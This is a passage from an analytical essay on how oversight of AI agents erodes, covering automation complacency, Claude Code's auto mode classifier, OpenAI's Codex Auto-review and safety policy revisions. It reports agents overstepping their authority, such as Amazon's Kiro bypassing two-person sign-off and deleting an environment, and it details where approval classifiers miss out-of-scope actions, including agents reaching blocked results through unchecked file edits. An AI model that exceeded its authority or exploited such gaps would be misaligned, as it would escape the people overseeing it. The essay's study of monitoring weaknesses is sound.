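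The automation in these experiments failed much more often than a real autopilot, and the participants were not professional pilots. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of later research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

Neville Moray raised a more basic objection in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003). Someone with several things to watch should look less often at the one that rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result. To prove complacency, researchers therefore have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have, not just that they missed a failure. Likewise, the purchasing manager's company can't call her complacent until it has decided how much checking a $600 order deserves.

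### Do people lose the skill to check?

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the system on some days and switched it off on others, which let the researchers see how doctors performed without it.

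In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The comparison covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 before and averaged 27.6 years of experience. If experts can lose a fifth of their detection rate within months, companies that rely on human checkers should worry that their checkers' skills may decline too.

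But the AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest at the start, which could be regression to the mean. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

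Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their rate before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. A fall both with and without the AI would also fit a simpler explanation, that the patients had changed or the clinics had become busier.

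A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
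|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. But the Norwegian and Polish studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The studies measured different things, but a modest loss of skill would be compatible with both. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

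Other evidence is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a further colonoscopy study, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal".

Software engineers describe a similar worry. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025), the developer of Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode. One engineer worried less about losing the skills themselves than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Others were relaxed about it, and some deliberately solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills. The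 answers were not anonymous, and they are evidence of what engineers feared, not of how well they checked code.

The loss of skill is therefore the least certain part of the loop, but the loop doesn't depend on it, because even an expert won't catch errors in orders they approve without opening.

### What users of a coding agent permit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest set of figures on how people change their supervision. It studies how people used Anthropic's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and much of it concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval.

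Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next stop. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

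The increase in turn length applies only to the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic still finds the increase informative because it was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. This suggests that greater trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product contributed to it, as well as more capable models.

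These figures support two readings. They may show automation creep, in which people start by approving every action, find that nearly all of them are fine and stop looking, without any organisation ever reviewing the change. Anthropic favours the other reading, that users have moved their attention to where it is more useful. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work, watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

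The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for Anthropic's reading, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, as Anthropic acknowledges. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a less flattering conclusion from the same data, that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

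Another weakness is that the comparison between new and experienced users covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had therefore averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. If so, part of the increase reflects which users stayed rather than a change in their behavior.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This pattern would be consistent with earned trust, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate would not reflect any error that both Claude and the user overlooked.

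Outside Claude Code, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. This explanation is based on workload, as in Rasmussen's model, and does not show that complex tasks need less checking.

None of these statistics includes errors that users missed. To choose between the readings, someone would have to sample auto-approved sessions, have experts look for harmful actions and count how many the users stopped in time. Even a favourable answer might not apply outside software, because people can often test software by running it, while a buyer has no such test for whether the company is overpaying for paper.

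### Broad rules and disabled prompts

Users can also widen a boundary by writing standing rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run certain shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a general-purpose programming language such as Python.

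As Anthropic notes, a rule that allows Python permits almost anything in practice. The agent can write and run a Python program that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. The rule sounds narrow, and many users probably thought they were approving a tool they use every day. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it exempted "orders from the usual marketplace" from approval and the marketplace sold everything.

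A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This permission is easier to grant than to withdraw. The prompt appears in the middle of a task, when the user most wants it gone, and one click removes it. Afterwards the user sees no reminder that the permission exists, and has to remember it to withdraw it.

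When permission prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do exercise judgment when a question seems worth answering. But in an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer. This is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention of people who must approve many mostly harmless requests.

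### Does the design of agents cause the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the fault lies less with users than with the way companies build agents. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent have to supervise it while doing their own work. They must follow the agent's plan, remember what it has done and anticipate what each action might lead to, while it produces text and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

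Mitchell and colleagues also describe a second loop, in training. Developers train and evaluate models partly on user approval. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than one that raises doubts. If developers count that approval as success, later models will tend to produce more such summaries, which makes careful checking even rarer. This loop could change the agent itself, whereas the purchasing company's loop distorts only the evidence about its agent. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed product.

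Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that explanations require attention, which is already scarce, and that no interface prevents the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that laws and safety policies rely on human oversight now, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users is a poor way to replace it.

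The reply about adaptation is the weakest of these, because Anthropic's figures suggest that some users do adapt, by approving less and interrupting more. Much of the evidence for declining skills is also preliminary, including engineers' self-reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The Norwegian trial shows that decline isn't inevitable. The argument about design is stronger because it holds even if nobody loses any skill. People who are asked dozens of routine questions in the middle of other work will answer them without much thought. Even a manager with perfect judgment would do better with five well-chosen orders a day than with two hundred.

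### What a count of incidents can show

Some cases of creep that end in harm reach the public record. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into twelve kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under more than one. They coded 44 incidents, or 6%, as "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission for one purpose gradually extends to broader activities. The agent was leading the task in 28 of these incidents, and a person was involved at every step in the other 16.

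In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Nobody had decided that an agent could take an engineer's place in a two-person check, and the company tightened its review requirements only after the incident.

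The count shows that such failures happen, at both high and low autonomy, but not how common they are. Like the inquiries into Challenger and the 737 MAX, it leaves out cases that caused no harm. It also depends on what journalists and others report. Overextension accounts for 12% of the incidents in which the agent led and 4% of the rest. Autonomy might make overextension more likely, or the gap may only reflect which stories reached the public, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which implies that the search missed about 230 incidents in all.

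The category also differs from automation creep. It includes Microsoft's Copilot returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. In that case, access continued after it was withdrawn, but it did not expand. The incident closest to the complacency loop is in another category, dependency. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months died when the car drove under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. Wang and colleagues conclude that a long period without trouble is a poor safeguard, because people stop supervising during such periods.

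### When approval only ratifies practice

By the time a review panel meets, automation creep may already have decided the outcome. Suppose someone proposes in June to raise the purchasing agent's limit from $500 to $2,000. The manager has approved every order in that range since February and wants to stop spending her Friday afternoons on approvals. The proposal looks almost free of risk because it would change little about what happens to the orders. The approval record also looks excellent, but the manager approved those orders without reading them.

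Whether the proposal looks safe depends on the baseline. The higher limit makes things no worse than what the manager does now, but it might let through many more bad orders than a manager who opened every one, as the rule intended. Anthropic used current practice as its baseline when it tested an automatic reviewer before making it the default, asking whether the reviewer was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is the right question for someone choosing between the two. But the less carefully people check, the easier it is for the reviewer to pass, and passing doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

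Refusing the proposal isn't clearly better. If the panel keeps the $500 limit and the manager keeps approving orders without checking them, the company will continue to believe it has a safeguard that it doesn't. A $2,000 limit with a monthly audit of prices could well be safer than a $500 limit that isn't enforced. The panel can reasonably approve what people already do if it has evidence, other than the practice itself, that the agent handles those orders well without supervision.

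The panel can look for signs of creep before it decides. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether the time people spend on each review falls while their approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. If a manager took four minutes per order in January and takes three seconds in June, that drop is a sign of creep that the error count leaves out. Both measures involve monitoring employees, and staff who know they are being timed can leave orders open for longer.

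Formal approval also makes creep harder to undo. While the limit is $500, the manager can restore the safeguard on any Monday by going back to reading the orders. Once the panel has raised the limit to $2,000, orders between $500 and $2,000 no longer reach her, and the panel would have to make a new decision to restore her review.

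## How AI developers have widened what their agents may do

AI developers also widen their agents' boundaries deliberately, and some publish their reasons. The fullest public record concerns Claude Code. Early in 2026, its users had to approve most of its consequential actions. By the autumn, the default was for a second AI model to approve them instead, and Anthropic was extending this arrangement to most of its other apps.

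### From the user's approval to a classifier's

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents on the market, gives the starting point. Claude Code could read files in the folder where the user had started it, but it needed permission to run a command, edit a file or read files elsewhere. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic called this a safe default, but one that kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic offered *auto mode* as a middle path between manual approval and switching off all the checks, and then extended it in stages:

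| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence offered | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview on the Team plan | Tests on real and synthetic actions | Longer tasks with fewer interruptions, at less risk than switching off all checks |
| 10 July | Option for all Claude Code users | None in the one-line notice | None in the one-line notice |
| 14 August | Default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | A study of human approvers, a comparison of real sessions and two outside security tests | Typical users approve by reflex, and auto mode stops more dangerous actions |
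| 22 October (announced) | Default in most Claude apps on those plans | The results for Claude Code | Safe actions go ahead without interrupting the user |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a *classifier*, a separate AI model, decides in the user's place whether an action may run. Actions that only read files run immediately, as do edits inside the project, because version control lets the user inspect them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length about anything it has flagged.

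The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude has to stop and ask the user.

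In March, Anthropic reported a classifier's results on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. This third set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

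In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In March, Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. Anthropic intended it for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the extra effort.

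The August decision also affected the second group. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, an article for the technology site 9to5Mac, that the new default took effect on 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, and anyone could return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. But careful users who had never changed their settings now had to act to keep a safeguard they used to get by default.

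### The case for the August default

Anthropic argued that the safeguard it was replacing barely worked. Its main evidence was a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared their decisions with the classifier's on the same commands:

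| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the classifier allowed. The classifier also blocked 96% of the commands that testers noticed, which partly addresses the concern about careful reviewers.

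The testers had less reason to be careful than developers whose own files are at risk, so real users may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether some people would catch nearly all such commands. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's misses in March mostly involved doubtful consent. Anthropic gave no updated miss rate for such cases in August.

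Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode could still have the higher rate of such harm across all sessions if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

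Two outside organisations tested the system's security. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 trials than to 720, and the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 4%. The classifier in auto mode may also have contributed little to this result, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks off.

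Anthropic also cited benefits. Among business customers who had adopted the tool, people using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have been more likely to choose it. Inside Anthropic, the classifier had stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units, which would have disrupted other people's training jobs. Anthropic concluded that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

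Switching to auto mode gives the agent less authority if the user had turned off all checks, but more if the user had been reading every prompt. Auto mode suspends broad standing rules, such as permission to run any Python command, and Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets or code to outsiders.

The October extension has the weakest published support. Anthropic said it had used what it learned to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data were only for Claude Code. Developers can inspect a code change before releasing it and can often undo it, but nobody can unsend an email. Anthropic may have tested the other apps privately, but the public evidence concerns a different kind of work. Under Shajari's scheme, that evidence would not be enough without an argument that it also applies to those apps.

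Auto mode has also become Claude Code's default beyond the original plans. According to Anthropic's user guide *Choose a permission mode*, sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. The guide still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

### What outside researchers found

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but vague limits, all for routine software operations such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of code. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

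Part of the problem was that 37% of all changes were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload, and do not consider the two figures contradictory.

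*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same 128 requests. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. The automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approved 78 of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

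The main cause was missing information. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the rule, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

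| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | The same, with the rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | The same, with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests differs from the first result because the classifier's decisions vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts.

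These results suggest that writing the boundary down may help more than improving the reviewer. They also show that a classifier can't fully replace a person. The user who wrote the vague request knows whose files they meant and can notice the mistake if they read the prompt, but a classifier can't recover that knowledge if the user never wrote it down.

Reading the command isn't always enough either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clean up and rebuild a program. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script the command calls. A careful person who read only the command would make the same mistake as a classifier. The paper's system first runs each command in an isolated copy and shows the reviewer its effects. In tests with harmful behaviour hidden inside tools, harm occurred in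 7.8% of tasks under this system and in at least 35% under each of six existing ones. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result does not measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

### How the baseline decides the answer

Whether the August widening was justified depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is clearly safer than no checks at all, and much safer than the typical user, at least for obvious dangers. It may well be worse than a careful user who knows what the request meant, as Anthropic suggested in March. None of these studies measured how well careful users handle vague requests, so the size of any loss is unknown.

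The amount of work also matters. If an agent attempts $N$ dangerous actions and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of them, the number that go through is

$$\text{harmful actions} = N \times m$$

In the tester study, $m$ was 86.4% for people and 11.0% for the classifier. Auto mode would therefore let fewer dangerous actions through unless the agent attempted nearly eight times as many. That margin is wide, but $N$ will grow because auto mode is meant to let agents do more. Even if $N$ stayed the same, the classifier would let through more than twice as many dangerous actions as a careful reviewer who catches 95% of them (an invented figure).

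Based on the published evidence, auto mode passed Anthropic's own test for Claude Code, which was a comparison with an average user. But Anthropic did not say what rate of harmful actions it would accept, so nobody can check the remaining risk against a stated limit.

Changing the default also treated users with different baselines alike. Software that caught nine in ten bad orders would be much better than the purchasing company's manager in June, who approves the queue unread, but it might be worse than the manager in January, who compared quotes. Anthropic could have kept manual approval for users whose records showed that they read the prompts, though it would have needed a way to identify them. The next widening will probably use auto mode as the baseline, because few users will still be approving actions by hand.

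### Codex and a browser agent

OpenAI faced the same problem with Codex but chose a different default. Early versions had a single control with three settings (suggest, auto-edit and full-auto), according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), a practitioner's guide. Later versions have two controls. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission, and the *sandbox*, which the operating system enforces, determines what it can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the default sandbox also blocks network access.

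In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three.

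Trębacz and colleagues give nearly the same reasons as Anthropic. Frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Because real traffic at OpenAI contains few dangerous actions, the researchers mostly tested safety on synthetic cases. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt-injection attack. To measure usability, they also report that it approved 99.1% of the real requests it saw. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so this figure has to be read together with the safety results.

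OpenAI's Auto-review widens Codex's operational boundary by replacing the human reviewer, even if every other setting stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that Auto-review expands what Codex can do without human intervention. OpenAI's documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate for the sandbox, whose limits stay the same.

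OpenAI did not make Auto-review the default. The Chinese version of its permissions guide, *权限*, recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks. Desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. The two companies made similar arguments for automatic review, but only one changed its default. The sandbox may explain part of the difference, because it leaves users fewer actions to approve and so tires them less. Codex has also become stricter in some respects. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the full-auto option and made the sandbox on Linux and Windows fail closed, which means it refuses an action when it can't apply the protection.

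Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, in stages by subscription plan. The agent can click links, type text and fill out forms using accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic made it generally available on 26 August 2026. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* reports that the side panel became part of Cowork, a version of Claude that also works on the desktop, the web and phones. Max and Team subscribers got this version first, and Pro subscribers followed over the next few weeks.

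A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect at first, but not what the agent may do for each of them. It produces evidence for the next stage only if someone checks the results before that stage begins. The new version also combined permissions, because the user's connections to other services now worked in the browser. Zhang and Zhang's warning about combined tools applies here, because the agent also reads untrusted web pages.

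### AI-led research inside Anthropic

AI developers also give their agents growing responsibility for in-house research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, chat messages and documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. No kind of task had reached the top level, at which AI works without human involvement. More than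 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher.

The estimate depends on Claude's judgement of Claude's role, so both models could make the same mistake. It also measures who does the work, not what the agents may do without approval. The share could rise without any boundary review if researchers gradually handed over more of each task. That would be automation creep if the researchers had stopped checking the results, but the trust would be earned if they had good evidence that the results were sound.

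Automated systems do most of the monitoring as well. In August, agents inside Anthropic made more than a billion decisions, and a real-time monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for examination, and about 50 of those reach a person. The low block rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches most dangerous actions.

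Outsiders have had some access to the evidence. The independent evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of its reasons because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

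### Rising capability as the rival explanation

Agents may have gained authority simply because they became much more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, measures this with *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grew about two and a half times between auto mode's preview in March and its adoption as the default in August.

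With progress this fast, a limit that suited the agents of early 2025 would have blocked much useful and safe work a year later. Rising capability also explains the growth in AI-led research fairly well, even though the share of research that Claude led grew much more than time horizons, which roughly tripled between February and August. If many research tasks take a person about a day, agents may become able to lead most of them at around the same time.

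Capability explains the approval decisions less well, because a time horizon measures whether an agent can finish a task, not whether it stays within its authority. When Yang and colleagues used a stronger OpenAI model to judge out-of-scope actions from Codex, it missed 82 of 84, up from 77. A stronger Qwen model missed 26 of 35, up from 25. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to judge any action that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

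Trębacz and colleagues found the opposite in OpenAI's evaluations, where more powerful models were better at recognising risks and users' intentions. The two results may be compatible, because a stronger model can make better use of the information in a request but can't apply a rule that nobody stated.

Kinniment and colleagues' update also covers tasks that depend on judgement, where models did worse. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff thought none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a vague request covers a particular action is probably more like these tasks than like writing code that a computer can check.

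As agents improve, a narrow boundary also rules out more useful work. Anthropic argued that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours. This is a good reason to want a wider boundary, but it concerns the benefit of widening it, not the risk. In Rasmussen's terms, a more capable agent increases the pressure towards the safety edge, whether or not it also moves that edge outwards.

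### Extending autonomy as trust grows

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that developers should aim for a future in which people can trust agents with the same permissions as employees. They say that this future has not arrived and that Auto-review may not be its final form. They place it in the "far future", but add in a footnote that this could mean as soon as late 2026. In March, Anthropic stated a less ambitious aim for auto mode, which was to make autonomous work substantially safer than work with no safeguards. It expected the mode to become more secure as the classifier and the models' judgement improved.

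A policy of extending autonomy as trust grows reflects earned trust only if the developer also decides what counts as evidence of trust and what would reduce it. Employees' permissions are a helpful comparison because employers normally limit them to a role and withdraw them when the role ends. The comparison is weaker for accountability, since an employee who abuses a permission can lose their job or face prosecution.

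Anthropic and OpenAI have both pointed to their own staff's use of automatic approval. Willison quotes Anthropic employees saying that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. At OpenAI, Auto-review accounted for most token use in the Codex desktop app, and Trębacz and colleagues write that its growing share made them more confident about offering it more widely. Heavy use by experts who would notice serious failures is some evidence of safety. But people also choose automatic approval for convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would also be convenient.

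## When developers revise the standards they review themselves by

Reviewers can widen a boundary without breaking any rule if they can also change the rules. Suppose the purchasing panel may raise the agent's limit only while fewer than 1% of orders contain a serious error. In March, an audit finds serious errors in 1.4% of orders. The panel, which wrote the rule, decides that 1% was unrealistic, changes the figure to 2% and raises the limit at the same meeting. An auditor who checks only for compliance would find nothing wrong. The panel may even be right that 1% was unrealistic, if that figure was a guess.

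AI developers are in the same position when they revise their *safety frameworks*, the published policies on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks mostly govern whether a company may train, use or release a model at all, unlike the permission settings in its products. They also cover the company's internal use of AI to do AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies and provisions for updating the policy in twelve.

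### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central promise, that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outran its safety procedures. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and Anthropic's online update log record the main changes since then:

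| Version | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt unaided triggered stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing and faster preparation | The original level did not warrant stricter safeguards |
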